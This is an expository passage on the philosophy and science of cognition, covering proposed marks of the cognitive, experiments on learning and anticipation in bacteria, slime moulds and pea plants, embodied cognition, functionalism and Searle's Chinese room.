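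Rowlands leaves a full account of this integration for later, and argues that people who think cognition is always in the head need one just as much. They may, but the most important condition is still unexplained. An astronomer who has used the same telescope every night for thirty years may depend on it as much as Otto depends on his notebook. To decide whether the telescope is part of the astronomer's cognition, we would need to know what kind of integration is required, and how much.

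Adams and Garrison suspect that Rowlands can't explain this without going in a circle. In a later book, Rowlands describes a "person", for this purpose, as roughly an organism that can detect changes around it and adjust its behaviour, which bacteria and plants can do. If Rowlands excluded them by requiring a cognitive subject, the definition would use the word it is meant to define.

Adams and Garrison also give the example of walking around a corner, which makes new information available and leads to a new perception. It seems to meet the conditions, but few people would call walking a cognitive process. Rowlands answers by appealing to proper function, presumably because walking is for getting from place to place, but Adams and Garrison are not persuaded.

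Rowlands's method for finding the conditions is also less neutral than it looks. Every process in Marr's theory transforms information, but each also takes place in neural tissue and works in a particular way. Rowlands keeps only the first feature. Adams and Aizawa could use the same theory and keep the kind of mechanism as well, and their mark would then exclude the notebook.

Although Rowlands words the mark with "if and only if", he claims only that its conditions are sufficient and suspects that they are not necessary. A process that fails them might therefore still be cognitive, so nobody can use them to show that something lacks cognition.

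### Acting for reasons

Adams and Garrison propose that a system is cognitive only if it can act for reasons of its own. Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, quotes their explanation that such a system does one thing to achieve another and represents both the goal and the means.

Plants evolved to turn their leaves towards the light because those that did so got more energy. But Adams and Garrison think that nothing in the plant represents getting light as a goal, so this reason is not the plant's own. They say the same of Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans around a laboratory. To collect cans because it wanted a tidy office, Herbert would have needed some idea of what a can is, and they see no sign that it had one. In their view, a system's own reasons need not be conscious.

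Otto easily meets this condition, because he goes to 53rd Street to see the exhibition. But that doesn't settle whether the notebook is part of his mind. Adams and Garrison require the system to represent its strategy internally, and Clark and Chalmers would say the notebook is internal to the system made up of Otto and the notebook.

Elpidorou's main objection is that Adams and Garrison assume what they need to prove. They argue that bacteria are not cognitive because chemistry fully explains how bacteria move towards food. However, chemistry or physics may also fully explain what people do, and Adams and Garrison accept that this would not show that people lack cognition. Their argument therefore relies on the claim that no explanation of the bacteria's behaviour mentions the bacteria's own reasons. This shows that bacteria are not cognitive only if cognition requires reasons, which is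 what Adams and Garrison need to prove.

Adams and Garrison could instead assume that bacteria are obviously not cognitive and argue that their condition best explains why. Elpidorou replies that this would not support the claim that bacteria are not cognitive, and that many people would reject the assumption. Researchers who take the "biogenic" approaches that Sims describes in *A Continuum of Intentionality* look for cognitive strategies in all sorts of living things, including those without neurons.

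It is fair to test a definition against cases as long as both sides agree about them. Adams and Garrison could start with arithmetic, which everyone counts as cognition, and sneezing, which nobody does. But many different conditions would classify those two correctly. The conditions differ on harder cases, which are the ones the two sides disagree about. One example is slime mould, which can find the shortest route through a maze to food and anticipate regular bursts of cold.

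Elpidorou also offers a counterexample. After carbon monoxide poisoning damaged part of her visual system, a patient known as DF could no longer recognise shapes by sight. Shown a patch of fine lines, she could see that it was there but not whether the lines were horizontal or vertical. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale asked her to judge the angle of a slot in a disc, and she did badly, whether she answered in words or by setting another slot to match. But when they asked her to post a card through the slot, she turned the card to the correct angle with little difficulty.

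DF had a reason to post the card, since the experimenters had asked her to. But she had no belief about the slot's angle, so she had no reason to turn the card to that particular angle. Elpidorou argues that her success was still cognitive. It was not a reflex, because she could decide not to act, stop halfway and learn from her mistakes.

A defender of the condition could say that DF acted for a reason, but that the fine control of her hand was not cognitive. This reply is natural in the narrow sense of "cognition" but harder to maintain in the broad sense. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa count sensing and perceiving among the clearest examples of cognitive processing, so Adams would have to explain why the visual processing that guided DF's hand is different.

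Another defence is that DF's brain represented the angle of the slot even though she had no belief about it. Elpidorou doubts that this fits the theory, because Adams and Garrison say the relevant states must be able to represent things that are not the case. It is unclear whether the part of the brain that guided her hand can do that. Adams and Garrison (2014) defended their account against these criticisms in a reply also called *The Mark of the Cognitive*.

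### Consciousness and representation

None of these proposals makes consciousness a condition of cognition. Clark and Chalmers point out that many of the processes involved in retrieving memories and understanding language are unconscious, and Adams and Aizawa assume that a cognitive process need not be conscious. Rowlands comes closest to disagreeing, because he suspects that an unconscious process belongs to someone only because of its place in their conscious life. Even that would not settle the original dispute, because Otto is conscious and a supporter of extended cognition could say that his notebook has a place in his conscious life too.

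All of the proposed marks rely on representation, or at least on content. Adams and Aizawa require underived content, Rowlands requires the process to produce a representational state, and Adams and Garrison require represented goals. Adams and Aizawa note that their requirement is the weakest, because content might be spread across the whole state of a system rather than carried by a separate part. They believe that cognition involves separate representations, but they don't require it.

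In *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2017), the philosopher William Ramsey argues against defining cognition in terms of representations. He thinks research should find out whether cognitive processes use them. Including representation in the definition makes the claim that cognition involves representations true by definition, so it is no longer a scientific hypothesis. Ramsey adds that such a definition needlessly restricts the theories researchers can consider and tempts them to call almost any internal state a representation, so that the word no longer explains anything.

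For example, some psychologists think that a fielder can catch a high ball without working out where it will land. The fielder runs so that the ball keeps appearing to rise at a steady speed, and this leads to the right place. Suppose research showed that this skill involved no representations. If cognition is representational by definition, the finding would mean that catching a ball is not cognitive. Without that definition, it would mean that some cognition works without representations, which seems a more informative way to describe the same result.

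Someone could answer that a definition can itself come from research, as the definition of gold did. Adams and Aizawa see their conditions this way, and they have some evidence. People who hear "The horse raced past the barn fell" usually get stuck at "fell" because they have taken "raced" as the main verb. (The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.) Adams and Aizawa argue that listeners must be forming hypotheses about the sentence as they hear it, and a hypothesis has content. This is a good argument that understanding sentences involves content, but it doesn't show that every cognitive process does. Ramsey argues that researchers should leave that question open.

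"Representation" may also be too unsettled a term to use in defining others. The 736 researchers in the survey mentioned earlier seemed unsure when brain activity counts as a representation. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, who ran the survey, discuss whether scientists should reform the concept or give it up.

The survey was about brain activity, and philosophers can always stipulate a more exact meaning than researchers have in mind. Underived content is an attempt to do this, but Adams and Aizawa acknowledge that philosophers who accept it still disagree about what it is.

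## Does cognition require a brain?

Whether cognition requires a brain depends on the definition. On the broadest definition, every living thing is cognitive, including bacteria. Researchers have reported memory, learning and anticipation in organisms without neurons. Some of these findings are much better supported than others, and people who accept the same findings still disagree about whether these abilities count as cognition.

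### Definitions that don't mention neurons

The broadest definition comes from two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In *Biology of Cognition* (1970), Maturana insists that cognition is a biological phenomenon and can be understood only as one. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, he and Varela hold that "living as a process is a process of cognition". *Chilean scientist Humberto Maturana on the biology of knowledge* quotes this and the next sentence, which applies the claim to all organisms, "with or without a nervous system".

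Maturana and Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" for what they thought distinguishes living things, which they had previously called "circular organization". An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts and boundary. In a cell, for example, enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so they can keep working. The cell replaces both as they wear out, using raw materials from outside. Farnsworth counts a whirlpool as self-organising, because it keeps its shape while water flows through it, but not as autopoietic, because it doesn't make the water.

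According to Luisi, self-renewal involves cognition because a cell can renew itself only by interacting with its surroundings, for instance by taking in sugar and keeping out poisons. On this view, doing so successfully is already a way of knowing the environment. *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2022) reports John Stewart's even shorter version, "cognition = life".

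*Principles of minimal cognition* (van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006) proposes a narrower definition, "casting cognition as sensorimotor coordination", which requires an organism to link what it senses to how it moves. A bacterium meets this condition when it swims towards sugar but not when it digests the sugar, although Maturana and Varela would still count it as cognitive then because it is living.

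The third approach is a research programme called basal cognition, whose leading figures include Pamela Lyon and Michael Levin. Its introductory essay, *Reframing cognition* (2021), proposes to study how simple organisms "become familiar with, value and exploit elements of an ecological niche" while avoiding harm. The essay divides cognition into a toolkit of capacities, such as perception, memory, learning, decision-making, communication and valence (treating things as good or bad). Researchers can study the mechanisms behind each capacity separately.

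This makes the programme easier to test than a general claim about life, but the toolkit is not a neutral standard. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) says the toolkit was based on capacities researchers had already observed in bacteria. Finding that bacteria have cognition by this standard would therefore be unsurprising. The more informative results concern how closely each capacity resembles the one psychologists study under the same name.

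### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims towards nutrients such as the amino acid aspartate. It is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, and it steers by how the concentration changes as it swims, not by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The cell swims in a fairly straight line for about a second. Then one or more of the motors that drive its tail-like flagella reverse, and it tumbles for about a tenth of a second before swimming off in a new, largely random direction.
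2. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme inside it. When the enzyme is active, it starts a chemical signal that makes the motors reverse, so the cell tumbles.
3. Aspartate that binds to the receptors makes the enzyme less active. The cell then tumbles less often and swims further in the same direction.
4. Other enzymes attach small chemical groups, called methyl groups, to the receptors or remove them. Extra methyl groups make the first enzyme more active again, which cancels out the effect of the aspartate. This adjustment takes several seconds or longer, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a short time ago.

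A simplified formula shows why this is useful. Suppose the strength of the tumbling signal is 5 + *m* − *c*, where *c* is the present concentration of aspartate and *m* is the level of methylation, which slowly moves towards *c*. A cell that has been at a concentration of 2 for a while has *m* = 2, so its signal is 5. If it swims to a concentration of 4, the signal falls to 5 + 2 − 4 = 3, and the cell keeps swimming. If it stays at that concentration, *m* rises to 4 and the signal returns to 5. If it then swims back to a concentration of 2, the signal rises to 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, and the cell soon tumbles.

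The signal depends on the difference between the present and recent concentrations. The cell swims for longer when heading towards the source than when heading away from it, so it gradually approaches the source even though it picks each new direction largely at random.

Some researchers call the methyl groups a memory because they store information about the past that affects what the cell does next. This fits the definition in *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of slime mould research. Reid defines memory as the means by which information is stored and retrieved, and points out that computers have it too. Anyone who argues that bacteria are cognitive must therefore show more than memory in this sense, or accept that computers are cognitive too.

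It is less clear that the bacterium makes decisions. Reid defines decision-making as choosing among alternatives based on features the organism can perceive in them. The bacterium switches between swimming and tumbling according to what it senses, but it never compares two directions before swimming in one.

Some bacteria respond to one change in their environment in a way that prepares them for another that usually follows. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, note that some researchers call this learning, while others call it adaptation, because in most experiments the response evolved over many generations rather than being learned by a single bacterium.

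### Slime moulds

Boisseau and colleagues studied whether an organism without neurons could learn within its own lifetime. They used *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that lives in damp forest litter. It is a single cell with many nuclei and can grow large enough to cover a dinner plate. It crawls by extending parts of itself towards food.

One experiment tested slime moulds for habituation, which means responding less and less to a stimulus that turns out not to matter. People do this when they stop noticing a ticking clock. Each day, every slime mould had to cross a small bridge of jelly to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for 140 of them, caffeine for 70, and neither for 200. Slime moulds avoid both substances, but the doses were too low to harm them.

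On the first day, the slime moulds with plain bridges took about an hour to move onto the bridge and another hour to cross it. Those with quinine took two and a half hours to move onto it and four hours to cross. Within a few days, the quinine group was crossing twice as fast. On the sixth day, they spread across the quinine almost as broadly as the others did across plain jelly, though they were still somewhat slower.

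The slime moulds might have been tired, or have lost some of their ability to sense chemicals. To check this, the experimenters gave some of the quinine group a caffeine bridge on the sixth day, and some of the caffeine group a quinine bridge. These slime moulds avoided the new substance as strongly as if they had never crossed a bitter bridge. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as much as it had at the start, while the caffeine group's avoidance of caffeine returned only partly. Psychologists look for this pattern in animals, and *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* reports the same habituation to quinine after four days of training.

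Later research suggests how the habituation might work. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) used salt to look for its physical basis. CNRS News' *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them* reports that slime moulds habituated to salt contained ten times as much of it as others. Within two days they got rid of the salt and lost their habituation. When the researchers injected salt into slime moulds that had never crossed a salty bridge, these were "no longer naive" two hours later.

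The salt a cell has absorbed can count as a memory, because it results from past experience and affects later behaviour. It may simply make the cell less sensitive to salt outside, but every memory depends on some physical change. This kind of memory is very limited, however, because it works only for substances that the cell can take in. An animal can learn that a sound means food without absorbing anything from the sound.

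The salt results are also not entirely consistent. Reid describes a later study in which repeated exposure made slime moulds more likely to avoid salt, possibly because salt had built up inside them. According to *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, researchers have not adequately explored the mechanisms of slime mould habituation.

Anticipation looks more like what people ordinarily call cognition, because the organism responds to something that isn't there. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let slime moulds crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air. They made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, three times, at regular intervals, and the slime moulds slowed down each time. The air then stayed warm and humid, but many slowed down again when the next cold spell would have come.

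When the cold spells were an hour apart, 40% of the slime moulds showed no such slowing, 30% slowed once, 20% twice and 10% three times. Later, a single cold spell could make the hourly slowing return, as if they had recalled the rhythm. But this happened only with intervals of 60 minutes, not 40 or 80, so Saigusa and colleagues were unsure whether it was recall.

Their explanation uses no representation of time. They assume that the cell contains many chemical cycles, each running at its own speed, and that the cell crawls more slowly when many of them are at a low point together. Cold pushes every cycle towards its low point. If the cold comes at 0, 60 and 120 minutes, cycles that take 60 minutes are near their low point each time, so each cold spell synchronises them further. Cycles that take 50 minutes are at a different stage each time. At 180 minutes, the 60-minute cycles reach their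 low point together and the cell slows down, even though the air is warm.

A simple mechanism doesn't rule out cognition. Reid notes that rats, like slime moulds, seem to time intervals with an internal oscillator. If a rhythm in the brain can be part of a rat's cognition, simplicity is not a good reason to deny that a slime mould's rhythm is cognitive.

In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in another single-celled organism. They exposed 21 amoebae to four flashes of blue light, which slows the flow of fluid inside them. When a fifth flash was due but did not come, the typical speed of the flow dropped by about 30%. The flow slowed by more than a fifth at some point during the missing flash in 19 of the 21 cells, but eight cells slowed by as much in one of the undisturbed periods before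 the flashes began. The group as a whole showed no clear effect when the sixth and seventh flashes were also omitted, and the researchers who measured the speeds unavoidably knew which part of the experiment they were measuring.

### Pea plants

The evidence for learning in plants is weaker. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tried to condition pea seedlings much as Ivan Pavlov conditioned dogs. Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food was coming, and the seedlings were supposed to learn that air from a fan showed where light would come from.

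Forty-five seedlings each grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew into one arm for 90 minutes, and a blue light came on for an hour, starting 30 minutes before the fan stopped. The fan and the light were always in the same arm for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for the others. The position of the light changed between sessions. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 had only the fan and 19 had neither the fan nor the light.

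All 19 seedlings without a fan grew towards the arm where they had last had light. With a fan that always indicated the other arm, 17 of 26 seedlings grew towards that arm instead. These were 8 of the 13 trained with fan and light together (62%) and 9 of the 13 trained with them apart (69%).

The difference from the 19 controls is large, but it may not show learning. Markel (2020), in a later replication attempt, *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, pointed out that the fan might just disrupt the plants' growth towards the light, leaving them to grow in either direction at random. If so, the chance of 17 or more out of 26 seedlings growing the predicted way would be about 8%. The original result is therefore good evidence that the fan affected the plants' growth, but weaker evidence that they had learned to associate it with light. Gagliano and colleagues did again find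 a majority following the fan in a second experiment, when they trained the plants during their normal daytime.

Markel repeated the main experiment with 203 seedlings that could be scored, and the scorer did not know how each had been treated. Seedlings with a fan did not differ significantly from those without one. But Markel's control seedlings grew only slightly more often towards the last light, whereas in the original experiment they always did, which made any effect of learning harder to detect. Markel also used a different variety of pea and had to exclude about 40% of the plants, mostly because they grew too fast or too slowly. The replication is a good reason not to rely on the original finding, but it doesn't show that peas cannot learn.

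The two sides have not settled their disagreement. The original team called Markel's protocol unsuitable in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020). Markel replied in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that the differences between the two set-ups could not explain the failure to replicate. MINT Lab also tried to repeat the experiment, and its paper *A case study of learning in plants* lists eleven problems that any replication has to solve, from moving the seedlings to designing the apparatus.

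A more recent positive claim comes from *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, which reports that tomato plants exposed to ultrasound and drought together later responded to one as they had to the other. The study measured gene activity rather than growth, so it does not confirm the result with peas.

Conditioning can be hard to reproduce even in animals that have brains. Flatworms were famous subjects of learning experiments in the twentieth century, but *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* tried three methods on two species and found no evidence of conditioning. A failed experiment on peas therefore can't show by itself that learning requires neurons.

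### Information processing without thought

Someone can accept all the well-supported findings and still deny that these organisms have cognition. The bacterium and the slime mould process information, but nothing in the experiments shows that they think about anything. A person can think about rain on a sunny day and use the same thought to pack an umbrella, postpone a picnic or water the garden less. Philosophers call a representation "decoupled" if it can be used in these various ways when the thing it stands for is absent. The slime mould slows down when cold is due, but it has not been shown to use its internal rhythm for anything else.

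Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims explain that Fred Adams has a more specific requirement, that cognition must involve states that represent things in one way rather than another. Lois Lane can believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, although they are the same person. A bacterium's receptor either binds aspartate or doesn't, and there seems to be no difference between detecting aspartate as food and detecting it as a particular molecule. Lars Chittka similarly thinks that describing plants as cognitive suggests that they think, when they only process information.

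This position doesn't assume that cognition requires a brain. If cognition requires concepts or decoupled representations, researchers can look for these anywhere, and the fact that they have found them only in animals with nervous systems is a discovery. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims cite other critics who make a related point about words. Loy and colleagues argue that there is no conclusive evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons is anything like the learning that cognitive scientists study. Carrie Figdor warns that the same mathematical model can fit a bacterium and an animal without showing how their behaviours are related.

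Supporters of basal cognition reply that people who say cognition requires neurons are assuming what they need to prove. Boisseau and colleagues point out that researchers often equate learning with changes in neurons, which rules out learning in a slime mould before anyone has tested one. Reid adds that organisms without brains also have to find food and avoid danger in a changing world, so they can benefit from storing and using information.

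The reply works well against a definition that simply mentions neurons, but less well against Adams, who requires a certain kind of representation. Its supporters need to show either that bacteria or slime moulds have such representations or that cognition doesn't require them. They also can't settle the matter by appealing to evolution. Complex cognition evolved from simpler processes, but those processes need not have been cognitive, just as the forelimbs from which birds' wings evolved were not used for flying.

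Maturana and Varela's definition has the opposite problem. If living is cognition, then bacteria are cognitive no matter how they behave, and the experiments with bridges and cold air are irrelevant.

Research on slime moulds can change how scientists explain cognition in animals. In one experiment that Reid describes, slime moulds showed no preference between a rich food in bright light, which they avoid, and a poorer food in the dark. Adding a third, worse option changed their preference between the first two. People make the same kind of irrational choice, which scientists have often attributed to particular brain regions or chemicals. Slime moulds have no brain, so this pattern doesn't require one, though its causes may differ in people.

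Slime moulds also leave a trail of slime and avoid places where they find it, which helps them escape from a U-shaped trap. When experimenters covered the whole surface with slime, so that the trail no longer stood out, the slime moulds did much worse. Reid says that Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein regard the trail as a case of extended cognition, like Otto's notebook. But the trail can be part of the slime mould's cognition only if the slime mould has cognition in the first place.

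### One theory, two boundaries

Gough describes Sims and Kiverstein's disagreement with Corcoran and colleagues (2020). Both sides use the free-energy principle, which began as a theory of the brain and which its supporters now apply to living things in general. Their dispute shows that a shared scientific theory may do little to settle whether cognition requires a brain.

According to this theory, organisms survive by avoiding states that would be "surprising" for their kind, such as a very low body temperature for a human. Surprise here means the negative natural logarithm of a state's probability. A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Free energy is a related quantity that is never lower than surprise, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

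Some organisms can also act to reduce future surprise. Suppose a lizard that stays in the shade is equally likely to end up comfortable, with a surprise of 0.7, or dangerously cold, with a surprise of 4.6. Its expected surprise is the average, 2.65. If moving into the sun is sure to keep it comfortable, its expected surprise there is 0.7, so it should move. In the full theory, the organism minimises "expected free energy", which also takes into account the value of gathering information.

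Corcoran and colleagues hold that true cognition requires the ability to consider situations that are not actual, using decoupled representations and a many-layered model of the world. A person who asks "what would have happened if I had taken the other road?" has this ability, and a bacterium presumably does not. They think this ability marks a sharp break in how living things deal with a complex environment, and that calling simpler organisms cognitive would hide this break.

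Sims and Kiverstein (2021) think minimising expected free energy is enough for cognition. They argue that even a bacterium does this when it prepares for a change in advance. For example, when *E. coli* enters a warm gut, it begins to switch off genes for using oxygen before the oxygen runs out. On their view, such behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of the future, because the organism's whole way of living can embody a model of its environment. They object to a sharp boundary because it would deny cognition to organisms that seem to learn and remember, and they would prefer a definition on which cognition shades gradually into simpler biological processes.

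Gough argues that neither side has shown the other is wrong. Neither seems to deny that the ability the other describes exists, or that scientists should explain how it evolved. Corcoran and colleagues worry about hiding an important break, but such a break could also fall between two kinds of cognition. It therefore supports their definition only if one already assumes that cognition begins there.

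Sims and Kiverstein worry that a narrow definition of cognition underestimates bacteria. Gough replies that someone could be amazed by what bacteria do without calling it cognitive, just as someone could admire a sophisticated robot without calling it alive. Kiverstein, who reviewed Gough's article, added that many researchers wrongly assume that behaviour without cognition must be rigid. But if that assumption is wrong, Corcoran and colleagues could say that bacteria can behave flexibly without being cognitive.

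### Starting from evolution

Two papers from 2025 suggest how researchers could make progress without first agreeing on what counts as cognition. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare cognition with "development", an organism's growth from egg or seed to adult. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of development either, but they have still found out how it evolved.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims think that doubts about cognition in simple organisms could prove as mistaken as some earlier doubts in biology. Their main example is the *Hox* genes, a family of genes that help determine which part of an animal's body grows where. In fruit flies, mutations in these genes can produce legs where the antennae should be. The biologist Ernst Mayr had considered it "quite futile" to look for shared genes in distantly related animals, but in the 1980s researchers found *Hox* genes in many animal groups.

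The comparison is encouraging but not exact. Biologists could recognise *Hox* genes in different animals by their DNA sequences, however they defined "development", but there is no comparable test for whether a slime mould and a rat share the same kind of memory. Similar behaviour may be inherited from a common ancestor, or it may have evolved separately through quite different mechanisms.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims acknowledge this difficulty and recommend using the evolutionary tree to distinguish the two cases. They also expect less from the programme than some of its supporters do. They predict that comparing organisms with and without neurons will become a normal part of the study of cognition but will not revolutionise it, just as the discovery of shared genes did not overturn evolutionary biology.

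Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, worries that if "cognition" covers every kind of regulation or responsiveness, the term will no longer distinguish anything from the rest of life. Nejad Kourki therefore traces the evolution of "coordination", by which an organism regulates its parts and behaviour in response to internal and external signals. In early animals, ordinary cells coordinated their activity among themselves. Later, some cells, such as neurons, specialised in coordination, and these eventually formed tissues and organs, such as brains. A biologist can study all three stages without deciding which one marks the start of cognition.

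In 2021 the philosopher Fred Keijzer, who co-wrote the sensorimotor proposal, coined the word "cobolism", by analogy with "metabolism", for the ways living things use structures, processes and outside events to keep their metabolism going. It applies to bacteria and people alike, and he hoped it would free researchers from relying on intuitions about which organisms have minds. Critics could still ask which kinds of cobolism are cognitive, but they would have a separate word for what all organisms have in common.

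### What experiments can decide

Some disputes about simple organisms are about facts, and others are only about how to describe them. The dispute over whether peas can learn to associate moving air with light is factual, and nobody yet knows the answer. The dispute over thale cress is about description. When an insect bites a leaf, the wound releases a chemical that sets off a wave of calcium, which travels to distant leaves and prompts them to defend themselves. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* reports no substantial controversy about this process, but people disagree about whether it is cognitive information processing or "sophisticated but non-mental physiology".

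The table shows how the main positions would probably classify three well-supported cases.

| Position | *E. coli* swimming towards food | Slime mould slowing before expected cold | Wounded plant warning its other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturana and Varela | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| van Duijn and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear: is a chemical defence a movement? |
| Sims and Kiverstein | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it prepares for further attack |
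| Corcoran and colleagues | No | No, unless it can consider what is not actual | No |
| Adams | No | No | No |

Further experiments could change some of these answers. For example, an experimenter could expose slime moulds to hourly cold spells and then, just before the next one was due, let them choose between a sheltered path and a shorter, exposed one. If they chose shelter only when cold was due, they would be using the stored rhythm to make a new kind of choice, which would be some evidence of a decoupled representation. That result would give Corcoran and colleagues a reason to reconsider the slime mould, but it would not change Maturana and Varela's answer.

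## Does cognition require a living or embodied system?

Many definitions of cognition mention neither life nor a body, so a machine could in principle meet them. Some philosophers and biologists argue that only living things can be cognitive, because only they have anything at stake in what they do.

The slogan "cognition = life" combines the claim that life is enough for cognition with the claim that life is necessary for it. Maturana and Varela held that life is enough. If so, every bacterium is cognitive, but a computer might be too. The claim that life is necessary rules out cognition in a computer that is not alive, but leaves open whether bacteria are cognitive.

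Someone can also reject both claims. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, define a cognitive system as one that learns from its own experience and uses what it learns flexibly to achieve its own goals. Organisms with only reflexes do not qualify. Gomila and Müller do not restrict the definition to living things, because ruling out artificial systems from the start would beg the question. They also require more than habituation, which gives a system no knowledge to use flexibly, so the slime moulds that got used to quinine would not qualify on that evidence alone. For machines, the hardest part to judge is whether their goals are their own.

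### Three claims about the body

Researchers use the phrase "embodied cognition" for at least three claims. A child who adds 4 and 3 on her fingers can illustrate all of them.

- **The body influences cognition.** People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers.
- **The body is part of some cognitive processes.** The child's raised fingers keep track of the total, so they are part of her calculation, much as Otto's notebook is part of his remembering according to Clark and Chalmers.
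- **Only a living body can have cognitive processes.** A robot that raised seven metal fingers in the same way would not be engaged in cognition at all.

Only the last claim rules out machines. A pocket calculator also displays its answers in base ten because humans have ten fingers. If moving fingers can be part of a child's addition, moving metal fingers could be part of a robot's. The second claim would exclude a program without a body only if every cognitive process had to include some part of the body outside the brain. A person who does sums with their eyes closed and without moving their hands seems to be a counterexample.

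Experiments on people can support the first two claims, for instance by showing that gestures help with a task, but they can't show that life is necessary, because every participant is alive.

Some AI researchers accept much of the embodied approach. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) adopt the "4E" view, on which cognition is embodied, embedded in an environment, enacted through interaction and extended into tools. They use it to argue that an AI system may have abilities that its language model lacks by itself. (Max van Duijn is not the van Duijn of the sensorimotor proposal.)

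### Does the material matter?

Functionalists think cognition doesn't require a living or embodied system. In their view, what makes something a particular mental state is its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Hunger, for example, is roughly the state that results from going without food and makes an animal look for food, unless fear or a competing need is stronger.

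Hilary Putnam defended this view in the 1960s against philosophers who identified each kind of mental state with a particular physical state of the brain. If they were right, an octopus could be hungry only if its brain could be in the same physical state as a hungry mammal's. Putnam thought the theory would be false if mammals and octopuses shared even one mental state that had a different physical basis in each. Philosophers call the idea that different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state "multiple realisability".

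*Beyond computational equivalence* (Palminteri and Wu, 2026) describes the computational version of functionalism, which defines a cognitive process by the series of operations that turns inputs into outputs, whether neurons, transistors or pencils on paper carry them out. The paper is about consciousness, but it endorses this view as a framework for cognitive science in general.

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence. They described a "physical symbol system", a machine that stores symbols, combines them into structures and transforms those structures. They proposed that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a symbol system, and that a large enough symbol system, suitably organised, could act as intelligently as a person.

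Newell and Simon offered this as a hypothesis that evidence could refute, though people sometimes treat it as a definition of cognition. The "necessary" part looks less secure than it did in 1976, because language models now multiply large arrays of learned numbers to do much of what researchers once hoped to achieve with explicit symbols and rules. Whether anything inside these models works like a system of symbols is still an open question.

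Putnam's octopus example shows that more than one kind of brain can support hunger, but octopuses are alive and have neurons, so it doesn't show that any material can. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) states the general idea more carefully in its "cognition thesis", which holds that cognition can emerge from many systems with different structures, "if they are arranged appropriately". The thesis doesn't specify the right arrangement, and an enactivist could answer that only living systems have it.

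Putnam later abandoned functionalism. In 1988 he argued that even a rock can be said to run any program, because its physical state is always changing and someone could invent a code that matches those changes to the program's steps. David Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if it would also have behaved correctly with other inputs. A calculator that shows 7 for 4 + 3 would have shown 8 for 4 + 4, but the rock has no such alternative responses. This seems a good reply, though it makes functionalism more demanding, because a system must then have the right internal organisation as well as a suitable description.

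Functionalists disagree about how much internal organisation matters to cognition. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a machine needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever structure supports it. The usual counterexample is a machine like one Adams and Aizawa imagined, which converses by looking up every reply in an enormous list.

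Palminteri and Wu answer that such a machine is logically possible but physically infeasible. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. If just one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them made sense, the list would still need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that converses well must therefore work out its replies somehow, though not necessarily as people do.

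### Searle's room

The best-known argument against computational functionalism is John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The rules deal only with the symbols' shapes, which don't determine what the symbols mean.

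Searle argued against the view that running the right program is enough for thinking, whatever runs it. He allowed that an artificial system could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, so he did not restrict thinking to living things. His argument is about understanding, so it matters most for cognition in the narrow sense. By a broad definition such as Neisser's, the Chinese room engages in cognition whether or not it understands anything, because it transforms, stores and uses its input.

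One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one would not know what the other understood.

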